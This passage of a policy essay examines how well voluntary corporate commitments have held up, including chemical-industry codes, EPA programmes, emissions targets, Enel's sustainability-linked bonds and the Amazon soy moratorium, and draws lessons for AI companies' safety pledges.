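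The table is probably most useful to people who care about enforcement. If harm is proportional to temptation, raising the breach cost from 10 to 30 prevents only another 8 per cent of the harm, whereas raising it from 70 to 90 prevents another 32 per cent. A small fine can therefore prevent much more harm when it is added to a promise that is already fairly strong than when it is added to a weak one.

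These results depend heavily on how common large temptations are. Suppose temptations become steadily rarer as they get larger, so that one of 50 is half as likely as one near zero and one near 100 almost never happens. A breach cost of 70 then holds in 91 per cent of cases, and about 22 per cent of the harm still occurs if harm is proportional to temptation. Less harm would also occur if the breach cost rose with the danger. But if AI companies' temptations are growing with every generation of models, large ones will be more common than past cases suggest.

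### Who will make a strict promise

A strict promise protects nobody if companies refuse to make it. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies what policymakers would lose by breaking a strong commitment as a key reason they avoid making one.

Suppose every company would accept a promise with a breach cost of 70, but only half would accept one so strict that they would never break it. If the companies are otherwise alike and harm is proportional to temptation, the looser promise prevents 49 per cent of the harm and the strict one 50 per cent. If harm rises with the square of temptation, the strict promise still prevents 50 per cent, but the looser one prevents only 34. In practice, the companies with the largest temptations would probably be the ones that refused, so the strict promise would prevent less than 50 per cent in either case.

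In *Loose knots*, Karlan and Linden (2025) tested a similar trade-off with children's savings in Uganda. They compared two kinds of school savings account, both meant for educational expenses. Children with the strict account got their savings back as a voucher that could buy only school supplies, while those with the looser account got cash they could spend on anything. The experiment involved 136 primary schools in or near rural areas, according to *Karlan and Linden (2014) on Savings for Education in Uganda* (2015), an outline of an earlier version of the paper. A looser account might attract more savers but do less to change how they used the money, so it wasn't obvious in advance which would help more.

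The children saved more in the cash accounts. Where the programme also reached out to parents, children with cash accounts spent more on school supplies, and their test scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. The standard error was 0.04, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.02 to about 0.18. The voucher accounts produced no such educational improvement.

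This is evidence that a looser commitment can achieve more than a strict one. But the gains in spending and scores came when the cash accounts were combined with outreach to parents. Perhaps the parents made sure the money went on school supplies, and the looser promise worked partly because they were monitoring it. That would fit the enforcement view at least as well as the case for limited commitments.

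The result is only weak evidence about companies. The children were saving for their own education, so a child who wasted the money bore much of the loss, whereas an AI company that releases a dangerous model imposes most of the harm on other people. A child also doesn't fall behind her classmates by saving while they spend, but a company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. And the person who writes a company's promise may not be the one who later decides whether to keep it, so a promise that would help an individual exercise self-control may do nothing to restrain a company whose executives never wanted it.

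Higher average participation is also worth less for safety than for savings if most of the danger lies in a few extreme cases. A child who wastes a third of her money can still spend the rest on books, but a company that keeps its promise for nine models can cause a catastrophe with the tenth.

AI companies probably found it easier to sign up to the Seoul commitments because they could write their own terms. But nobody offered them a stricter version, so it is impossible to know how many would have refused it.

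## Environmental pledges that cost little to break

A company that would lose almost nothing by breaking a promise can be expected to keep it only when keeping it also costs almost nothing. Researchers can test this with voluntary environmental pledges, which thousands of companies have made with no penalty for breaking them. Since 1987, companies with large American factories have had to report those factories' toxic chemical releases to the government, whether or not they had made a pledge, so researchers can compare the companies that pledged with those that didn't.

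### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. One of its principles was to make health, safety and the environment "a priority" in planning.

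The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never had.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and products. The companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies.

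Members also improved more slowly. After 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. The members' disadvantage in relative performance was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that method can detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left after 1990. So there is only shaky evidence that the code made members worse, and none that it made them better.

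The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half after the code was introduced, so a before-and-after comparison alone would make the code look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the code might deserve some credit for the fall, because it may have turned campaigners' attention to the companies outside the programme, which then cleaned up faster. If so, comparing members with non-members makes the code look worse than it was.

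Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and dealt with self-selection more directly. Part of their method relied on companies joining with all their plants at once. If Dow Chemical were under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would cost it less because it would have to do some of the work anyway. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

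By that estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Both versions make a large reduction in pollution unlikely.

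According to King and Lenox, a promise to pollute less could lead a company to pollute more because membership worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could not tell good companies from bad ones, so a poor performer could join, escape some of the pressure on it and put less effort into cleaning up. The same could happen with AI companies if publishing a safety framework satisfied people who would otherwise have asked harder questions.

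### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began writing to the chief executives of thousands of companies, asking them to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It aimed to cut national releases to 33 per cent below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 per cent below by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. None had to accept a target of its own, and any could drop out without penalty. In return they got certificates and favourable mentions in EPA reports. They didn't get gentler treatment from inspectors, since the EPA called participation "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008).

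The country reached the 50 per cent goal in 1994, a year early. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and credited the programme with a significant part of the decline there. They thought companies joined for public recognition and to avoid the costs of future liability and regulation.

Later researchers found other explanations for much of the decline. One problem was that the EPA counted from 1988, three years before it sent the first letters, so a company that had already cut its releases could join and take credit for those cuts. More than a quarter of the eventual reduction came before the end of 1991. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) examined 19 industry groups and found that the programme's effect disappeared after allowing for earlier reductions and the general trend.

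Another problem was that the law was already removing some of the chemicals. Two of the 17 damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required countries to phase them out by 1996. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, report that these two made up about 14 per cent of the 1988 total and fell by 86 per cent, while the other 15 fell by 40 per cent. That gives a total reduction of roughly

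0.14 × 86 + 0.86 × 40 ≈ 12 + 34 = 46 per cent,

so the two banned chemicals supplied about a quarter of it. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran left them out of a study in 2006 and found that the programme's effect varied by industry, with reductions in some and none in others. The remaining chemicals faced a milder form of the same problem, because a 1990 law had classified them as hazardous air pollutants and companies expected strict controls on them from 2000.

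What remains depends heavily on which companies are in the sample. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, give these reductions between 1991 and 1995:

| | Took part | Did not take part |
|---|---|---|
| 368 publicly traded companies | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 2,034 plants of publicly traded companies that had joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
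| All plants of companies that had joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |

These raw figures don't adjust for differences in size, location or earlier pollution. Vidovic and Khanna adjusted for these differences among the 2,034 plants, of which only 126 had signed up individually, and found no significant effect from signing up.

Bi and Khanna reached the opposite conclusion with a much larger sample of 12,463 plants. They estimated that plants in the programme cut their releases at a yearly rate 35 per cent higher than other plants, and that this held for the 15 chemicals the treaty didn't cover. If other plants were cutting by 8 per cent a year, for example, a participating plant would have cut by nearly 11. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also reports significantly faster reductions, but says the effect looks weaker in data on whole companies.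 That makes sense, because company-wide data mostly cover plants that didn't take part. The companies that joined owned 5,832 plants in Bi and Khanna's sample, and only 1,033 of them participated.

In the 2008 draft, though, only the plants that joined in the first year clearly did better. The EPA had invited the 600 biggest polluters first, and newspapers and neighbours had recently gained access to each plant's release figures, so those plants had reputations to repair. The programme probably sped up reductions at some of them, but by far less than the headline figure of 50 per cent, and it's hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of the publicity.

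Some changes in working methods seem to have lasted. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, which covers about 12,000 plants, reports that participants adopted more ways of preventing, recycling and treating waste while the programme ran, including for chemicals it didn't target. After it ended, the higher rate of adoption persisted only for recycling and treatment. These are counts of practices, however, and a plant can adopt many practices without polluting much less.

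### Emissions targets due in 2020

Responsible Care and 33/50 did not require companies to set numerical targets. Many companies have since set them, usually promising to cut their carbon emissions by a certain percentage by a certain year, which should make a breach easier to identify. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) tracked 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9 per cent) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31 per cent) disappeared. The remaining 633 (61 per cent) met theirs.

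Finnair's target was among those that disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when the target year arrived, the Finnish airline's financial statements didn't mention the old target. They instead listed two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Companies faced almost no penalty for breaking these promises. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, the tone of press coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet the same companies had gained better coverage and ratings when they announced the targets. If press coverage of a failure would have cost a company $10 million, a 3-in-88 chance of coverage would have meant an expected cost of only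 about $340,000. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that journalists mostly learned about outcomes from the companies themselves, so even that figure may be too high for a company that stopped mentioning its target.

Most companies met their targets, even though they had little to lose by missing them. But some had probably promised what they already expected to do, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020 regardless of what they had promised.

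The market may not have reacted because investors didn't know about the failures, or because they knew and didn't care. An independent register of targets and results might be enough to raise the breach cost in the first case, but would do little in the second. Jiang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, which is easy to believe for 85 of the 88 failures. It is harder to believe for banks and oil companies, because many people were watching them.

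### Banks and oil companies

In April 2021 a group of large banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing. Its members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for the most polluting industries. *Business as Usual* (Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses supervisors' records of bank loans in 19 European countries to test whether banks with such commitments lent differently.

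Banks with climate commitments reduced their lending to the industries they had named as priorities, but banks without commitments reduced theirs about as much. The data rule out an additional cut of more than 2.6 per cent by the committed banks. Sastry and colleagues also tested banks' frequent claim that they can do more good by continuing to lend and pressing borrowers to change. They found that borrowers were no more likely to set a climate target after their bank had set one, although the banks' environmental ratings rose.

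The alliance lasted four and a half years. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, as Republican politicians accused its members of boycotting fossil fuels and breaking competition law. Several large European banks followed, and in October 2025 the remaining members voted to end it. The banks probably left to escape political and legal trouble, not to profit from new loans. If the pledge had hardly changed their lending, leaving didn't free them to lend much more. Membership had been little burden and good for their image, and they left when that changed.

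BP's retreat is a much better example of yielding to profit. In August 2020, when oil was cheap, BP said it would produce 40 per cent less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. Prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. In February 2023, on the day it reported a record annual profit of about $28 billion, BP reduced the planned cut to 25 per cent. The difference was roughly 400,000 barrels a day, so every extra $10 of profit per barrel made the old target about $1.5 billion a year more expensive to keep. In March 2024 Shell also loosened its 2030 target for the carbon emitted per unit of energy it sells and dropped its 2035 target.

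In February 2025, BP abandoned its target for cutting oil and gas production and planned to spend more on both. Its profits had fallen, and an activist investor, Elliott Management, was pressing it to improve its returns. Either good or bad times can lead a company to give up a costly promise. BP's current earnings mattered less than how much more it expected to earn from oil than from the alternatives.

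BP announced each change itself and newspapers around the world reported it, so an outside auditor would have had nothing to add. BP's share price rose on the day of the 2023 announcement. Environmental groups and some pension funds objected, but they couldn't make the company lose more than it expected to gain.

### Whether profit or lack of checking was to blame

Lack of checking explains the forgotten 2020 targets fairly well. It doesn't explain BP, and it only partly explains Responsible Care's record on pollution, because anyone could look up what a member's plants released. In those cases, nobody outside the company could penalize a broken promise. That supports the enforcement view, but only if enforcement includes penalties as well as inspections.

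The evidence is less useful for judging whether a promise has to outrank profit, because hardly any of these pledges claimed to. Responsible Care came closest when it made safety and the environment a priority, but the wording produced no measurable reduction in pollution. A supporter of precedence commitments could fairly reply that "a priority" does not mean the first priority.

The strongest evidence that such pledges are not worthless comes from the same two researchers who found that Responsible Care raised pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants and 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent, counting only accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three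 to hospital.

Members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The 69 per cent reduction is an estimate from a statistical model in which those plants would have had 4.31 if their owners hadn't joined. The estimate is based on 304 accidents and is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weaker than the usual standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

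If the effect is real, it is very useful for telling the explanations apart, because the code, the companies and the lack of penalties were the same for accidents as for pollution, while the costs and benefits differed. In slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and that managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention. Workers also have an interest in helping. Cutting toxic releases, however, usually takes expensive new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might gain nothing by cutting them.

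So companies seem to have kept the promise only where they had little to gain from breaking it, as defenders of limited commitments would predict. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies needed the code even for measures that paid for themselves, because senior managers had neglected safety and the code directed their attention to it. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and at regional meetings those from leading companies pressed the laggards. Holden Karnofsky similarly thinks some teams would have neglected Anthropic's jailbreak filters without a public goal.

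From 2005, the trade association required every member to hire an independent auditor, which made it possible to test the other explanation, that nobody was checking. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports no detectable effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. These results suggest that the lack of checking was not the only problem.

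But a company passed its audit if it had a proper system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, whatever the goals were, as Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft of their paper. The auditors didn't check pollution. By 2002, laws and regulations covered three-quarters of what the original code asked for, up from 13 per cent in 1988, which left less for an audit to improve. The result is a reason to be wary of reviews that confirm a company has followed its own procedures. It is much weaker evidence about auditors who can measure the danger and stop a release.

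After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its assessments to the federal regulator, which carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful and called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Andrew King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that impartial checking also seems necessary. Nuclear companies could keep their promises more easily than chemical companies, though. There were fewer of them, and regulation protected them from much of the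 competition that chemical companies faced, so a plant that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't.

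## Environmental commitments with a stated price or a market at stake

BP did not have to pay anyone when it dropped its target for oil and gas production. Under some other environmental commitments, a company can back out just as openly, but it must pay a known price or risk losing a market it needs. If the cost of a breach matters as much as the earlier arithmetic implied, these commitments should work better than pledges that cost nothing to break.

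### Charging a department for its emissions

An internal carbon price is a charge an organisation puts on its own emissions. In the strictest version, each department pays for every tonne out of its budget. In a milder one, managers only add a notional cost per tonne when they compare options, such as a gas boiler and an electric one. Either way, the commitment yields by design, because a department can keep emitting if that is worth more to it than the charge.

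Suppose a university building emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and pays a charge of $40 a tonne, about what the US government estimated in the mid-2010s as the harm from each tonne. Its manager can save 100 tonnes by resetting the heating timers for $1,500, and 50 tonnes by improving the lighting for another $1,500. A new boiler would save 300 tonnes but cost $36,000 a year. The manager resets the timers and improves the lighting, spending $3,000 to avoid $6,000 in charges, but keeps the old boiler because a new one would avoid only $12,000 in charges. Emissions fall by 15 per cent, and the building pays $34,000 for the remaining 850 tonnes.

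Yale University tested a carbon charge in 20 buildings in the 2015–16 academic year, randomly assigning them to different versions of it. According to Building Design+Construction's *Yale launches carbon charge pilot program*, one group paid nothing, but its managers received detailed figures on their energy use and regular updates on what they would have owed under a carbon tax. Including this group was useful because a charge also draws attention to waste, and attention alone may change what people do. The chemical industry's code seems to have prevented accidents partly in this way.

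Many of the energy-saving measures were cheap. *Yale Tries a Carbon Tax* (Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition, 2017) reports that some residential halls offered prizes to the students who saved the most energy, and some managers found they were heating empty rooms. Others installed efficient lights and motion sensors. In July 2017, Yale extended the charge to more than 250 buildings, which produced nearly 70 per cent of the campus's emissions (Green Fiscal Policy Network, *Yale launches carbon charge for campus buildings and departments*, 2017). Kenneth Gillingham, an economist who studied the scheme, warned that a campus is an easy place to try a carbon charge because people there are "excited to try new things". The first twenty buildings were also too few to give a precise estimate of how much a charge cuts emissions.

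The effect of an internal price is harder to measure in companies. They choose whether to adopt one, so those that do may already differ from those that don't. If a company applies the price to every division at once, it also has no uncharged group for comparison.

A more basic limit is that Yale's charge restrained the managers of buildings but not the people who set the charge, who could lower it. The money stayed within the university, so Yale as a whole lost nothing when a building was charged. Similarly, if an AI company charged its product division for releasing a model without the promised filter, a chief executive who wanted the launch badly enough could waive the charge without telling anyone outside the company.

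### Enel's missed target

A company can't waive a payment it owes to outsiders. With a sustainability-linked bond, a company borrows from investors at an interest rate that goes up if it misses a stated target. In April 2024, Enel, an Italian power company and the largest corporate issuer of these bonds, announced that it had missed one of its targets.

Enel's target was to cut the carbon dioxide its own power stations emit to 148 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2023. It reached 160 grams, 8 per cent over the target. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* puts the figure at 365 grams in 2017 and 229 in 2022. Enel cut its emissions per kilowatt-hour by 56 per cent from 2017 to 2023 and needed a 59 per cent cut to meet the target.

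The miss raised the interest rate on ten bonds by 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point. Five of them were worth €5.75 billion in total and the other five $4.75 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. The extra interest each year is

0.0025 × €5.75 billion ≈ €14.4 million

on the euro bonds, and

0.0025 × $4.75 billion ≈ $11.9 million

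on the dollar ones. Together that makes about €25 million a year, the figure that GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* also gives. Over the remaining life of the bonds, TwentyFour Asset Management expects a total of about €83 million, while GlobalCapital puts the most it could come to at €96 million. Enel had seen this coming. A year earlier, S&P Global (2023) reported the company's own estimate of about €80 million.

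Enel had also tied loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit line. Bloomberg's *Enel Faces Higher Rate on €13.5 Billion Loan After Emission Miss* reports that the penalty on that credit line was only five basis points. That would come to €6.75 million a year if Enel borrowed the whole amount.

Is €83 million a lot? One way to judge is to divide it by the extra pollution. If Enel generates about 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year, 12 grams too many on each comes to 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, so the penalty on the bonds works out at about €35 a tonne. That is close to the $40 in the university example. But the penalty was a fixed sum, and the same €83 million would have bought a very different price per tonne if Enel had missed by less or more:

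| Emissions in 2023 (grams per kWh) | Excess over the target | Penalty per excess tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0.2 million tonnes | €415 |
| 160 (actual) | 2.4 million tonnes | €35 |
| 200 | 10.4 million tonnes | €8 |

So the bonds gave Enel a strong reason to meet its target if it was already close, but almost no reason to reduce a large shortfall. In Cooter's terms, this is a sanction, though a rather small one.

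### Penalties that may not hurt

The immediate cause of the miss was outside Enel's control. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments feared energy shortages and made power companies run their coal plants longer and harder than planned, which no penalty could have changed. Enel paid anyway, and GlobalCapital credits it for not trying to get out of it. The rate on the bonds went up whether or not Enel had a good excuse, so the company could not grant itself an exception. The excuse did protect Enel's reputation, though, and GlobalCapital thinks losing that would probably have hurt the company more than the higher payments.

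TwentyFour Asset Management called the €83 million significant but too small to materially affect Enel's credit profile. An investor quoted by IPE worried that events like this could weaken companies' motivation to meet their targets, much as the day-care fine seems to have weakened parents' motivation to be on time. Enel's case can't show whether this happens, because the company had already promised, in a bond it issued in January 2024, to reach 125 grams by the end of 2026.

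The penalty on that newer bond is small. The bond is for €750 million and matures in July 2028, and its rate rises by the same 25 basis points if Enel misses its target, according to the terms on FinancialReports. The rate also rises if too little of Enel's investment meets the European Union's green criteria, but missing both targets costs no more than missing one. Because the test is at the end of 2026, the higher rate could apply for at most about a year and a half and cost about €2.8 million.

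A company can profit from a promise it expects to break. Suppose investors who like green bonds accept a rate 0.1 percentage points lower than usual on a ten-year bond, and the rate rises by 0.25 percentage points for the last three years if the company misses its target. The company saves 10 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the amount borrowed and pays 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per cent in penalties, so it comes out ahead even if it is certain to miss. Anyone judging such a bond needs to know both the discount and the penalty.

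Critics also say that companies choose targets they are sure to hit. GlobalCapital and Josephine Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, which studies how bond markets treat the climate, both took Enel's failure as evidence that targets can be ambitious. It is, but a single miss caused partly by a war is weak evidence of how hard the target was when Enel set it. The target of 125 grams requires a 22 per cent cut in three years, and Enel managed 30 per cent in 2023 alone, though the remaining cuts may be harder.

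Investors also have little reason to enforce a promise of cleaner power stations, because they collect a penalty when the company breaks it. According to MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB)* (2024), Enel's affected bonds outperformed its others by 10 to 20 basis points after the announcement. Something similar could happen if an AI company owed its customers a refund for releasing a model without a filter. The customers would take the refund, but most of the danger would fall on other people.

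The Enel case also doesn't show how much the commitment changed what the company did. Enel's emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by more than half, but it may have closed coal plants and built wind farms because doing so was profitable. The best example of a promise with a measured effect involves soybeans.

### Refusing soy from newly cleared land

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the loss of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. By July, two trade associations whose members handled 90 per cent of the soy trade in the Brazilian Amazon had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land there. The associations kept renewing the ban, known as the Amazon soy moratorium, and in 2016 they removed its end date. They also moved the cut-off date for clearing land to July 2008.

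The moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to a fifth of their land. Traders were supposed to refuse soy from a farm that violated the moratorium, however low the price.

Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015) reports that 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest before the moratorium, and only about 1 per cent did afterwards. But the government was also protecting more land and punishing more illegal clearing in those years, so this comparison overstates the effect of the traders' moratorium.

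Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, used the ban's limits to separate its effect from other causes of falling deforestation. The ban covered only soy and stopped at the edge of the Amazon forest, where a drier region called the Cerrado begins. After 2006, yearly forest loss on Amazon land suitable for soy fell by 0.98 percentage points more than on unsuitable land nearby. The same gap was 0.42 points in the Cerrado, where traders had made no such commitment, so part of the Amazon gap was not due to the ban. Subtracting the Cerrado figure leaves about 0.56 points. The full statistical model gives 0.66, with a margin of error of 0.32.

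That was a reduction of about 35 per cent compared with what would have happened otherwise, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, though the true figure could be half that or half as much again. The moratorium accounted for about a quarter of the fall in forest loss on this land between 2002 and 2016. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that farmers had cleared forest nearby instead, but they couldn't rule out effects further away.

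Even the lower end of that range is far better than anything Responsible Care achieved on pollution. It helped that the moratorium penalized farmers who broke the rule and, for most of its life, cost the traders little. A farmer who cleared forest for soy stood to lose nine-tenths of the market, while a trader who refused that soy could buy from plenty of other farmers, because soy could be planted on old cattle pasture. *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026) reports that soy farming in the Amazon more than tripled in area during the moratorium, on land cleared before 2008.

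### Who watched the farms

A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies ran the monitoring. Each year it commissioned maps of soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite records of forest loss. It then used a public register of rural properties, and some field visits, to list the farms that had broken the rule. Traders had to check the list before buying soy. In the 2018–19 season the monitored area was equivalent to 98 per cent of the area growing soy, according to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, and the group examined every clearing larger than 25 hectares. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists each year.

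Monitoring and registration reached different places at different times, which let Heilmayr and colleagues estimate what each part contributed:

| In place on the land | Fall in yearly forest loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Moratorium alone | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Property registration alone | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Moratorium and registration | 1.15 |
| Moratorium and monitoring | 1.14 |
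| All three | 1.53 |

This is about the best evidence for the enforcement view. The same promise from the same traders had no detectable effect where nobody could connect a cleared field with its owner, and registration had no detectable effect without the threat of losing buyers. But farmers who meant to obey may have registered sooner because they wanted to sell to these traders, which would exaggerate the effect of registration.

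The working group measured the harm, using data that neither the farmers nor the traders controlled, whereas the chemical industry's auditors checked only procedures.

### When staying in became expensive

The traders stayed in the moratorium through years of political opposition. In 2019, members of President Jair Bolsonaro's government joined soy farmers in attacking it as an undemocratic breach of Brazil's forest law. The traders eventually left because of a tax bill.

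Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, passed a law in 2024 that withdrew tax incentives from companies in the moratorium from 1 January 2026. Estimates of the incentives' value differ about fivefold. The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025) reports that state auditors found grain traders had received about 4.7 billion reais in incentives between 2019 and 2024, or nearly 800 million a year. The president of the state's soy growers' association, which wanted the moratorium to end, put the figure at about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year, according to Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. For the 51 million tonnes of soy the state grew in 2025, these estimates work out to between about $3 and $15 a tonne.

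The traders' association, ABIOVE, announced its withdrawal on 5 January, four days after the law took effect. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) lists Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi among the companies giving up the commitment. ABIOVE said each company would meet the demands of global markets on its own.

Tax was probably not the only reason. Brazil's competition authority had called the moratorium "anticompetitive" in 2025 (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*), and a lawsuit in Mato Grosso sought more than a billion reais for farmers' alleged losses. Researchers later found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium area, which counts against the charge that the traders had acted as a cartel. But a trader deciding in December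 2025 had to consider the legal risk as well as the tax. AI companies that agree to pause together could also be accused of anticompetitive conduct.

The traders also had less to fear from customers than in 2006. China is the largest importer of Brazilian soy, and the growers' president said that Europe, whose buyers the moratorium was meant to satisfy, now takes less than 14 per cent of Brazil's soy exports.

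From March to June 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court tried to mediate and failed (Cardoso, 2026, *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia*). On 12 August it ruled that the moratorium was lawful but that states could withdraw tax incentives from companies that joined it. Traders are therefore free to renew the commitment, but Mato Grosso can withdraw their tax incentives if they do. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão have passed similar laws. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws*). At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

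It is too early to tell how much the moratorium's breakdown has increased deforestation. A study in the journal *Science*, whose authors include staff of Greenpeace and WWF-Brazil, projects another 1.4 million hectares of clearing by 2035. Growers respond that official deforestation alerts fell by 37.5 per cent between August 2025 and May 2026, while the moratorium was breaking down. But half of those months came before the traders left, and the government was enforcing its own laws throughout, so the fall is very weak evidence about the moratorium's effect. André Lima, who heads deforestation control at the environment ministry, expects clearing to keep falling if enforcement continues, though more slowly. Companies still face penalties for buying soy from illegally cleared land, and legal clearing makes up only 10 to 15 per cent of the total.

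### A good watchman and an open door

The three commitments differ a good deal in what it cost to give way, who kept count and how hard it was to leave:

| | Cost of giving way | Who measures | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale's carbon charge | A set price per tonne, which the building pays | The university | The university can end it |
| Enel's bonds | About €25 million a year | Enel, in its published reports | Repay the bonds |
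| Soy moratorium, for farmers | Most of their buyers | Traders, campaigners and government, from satellite data | Find a buyer outside the pact |
| Soy moratorium, for traders | Reputation and some customers | Independent auditors | Announce it |

Under the moratorium, farmers were closely monitored, but traders were free to leave. Enel was in almost the opposite position, since it reported its own emissions but owed the extra interest until it repaid the bonds. Nobody seems to have combined close monitoring with an obligation that is hard to leave. The traders could, for example, have signed contracts with their customers requiring each trader to pay a large sum if it left the moratorium before a certain date.

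To deter a company from leaving, a one-time payment would have to outweigh a tax benefit that comes every year. A payment of $1 billion equals nearly seven years of benefits on the auditors' figure, but only sixteen months on the growers'. A trader that expected the law to last would eventually find it worth paying. An annual charge for as long as the company stayed out, like Enel's higher interest rate, would match the yearly benefit better.

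### What the soy case says about precedence

Supporters of precedence commitments can cite this case as strong evidence for their view. Some of the world's largest companies kept a promise for almost twenty years while it was cheap, called it a proud legacy, and dropped it in the first week that it became expensive. Anyone who had judged the traders by their record in 2025 would have badly overestimated how much they were willing to pay to keep it.

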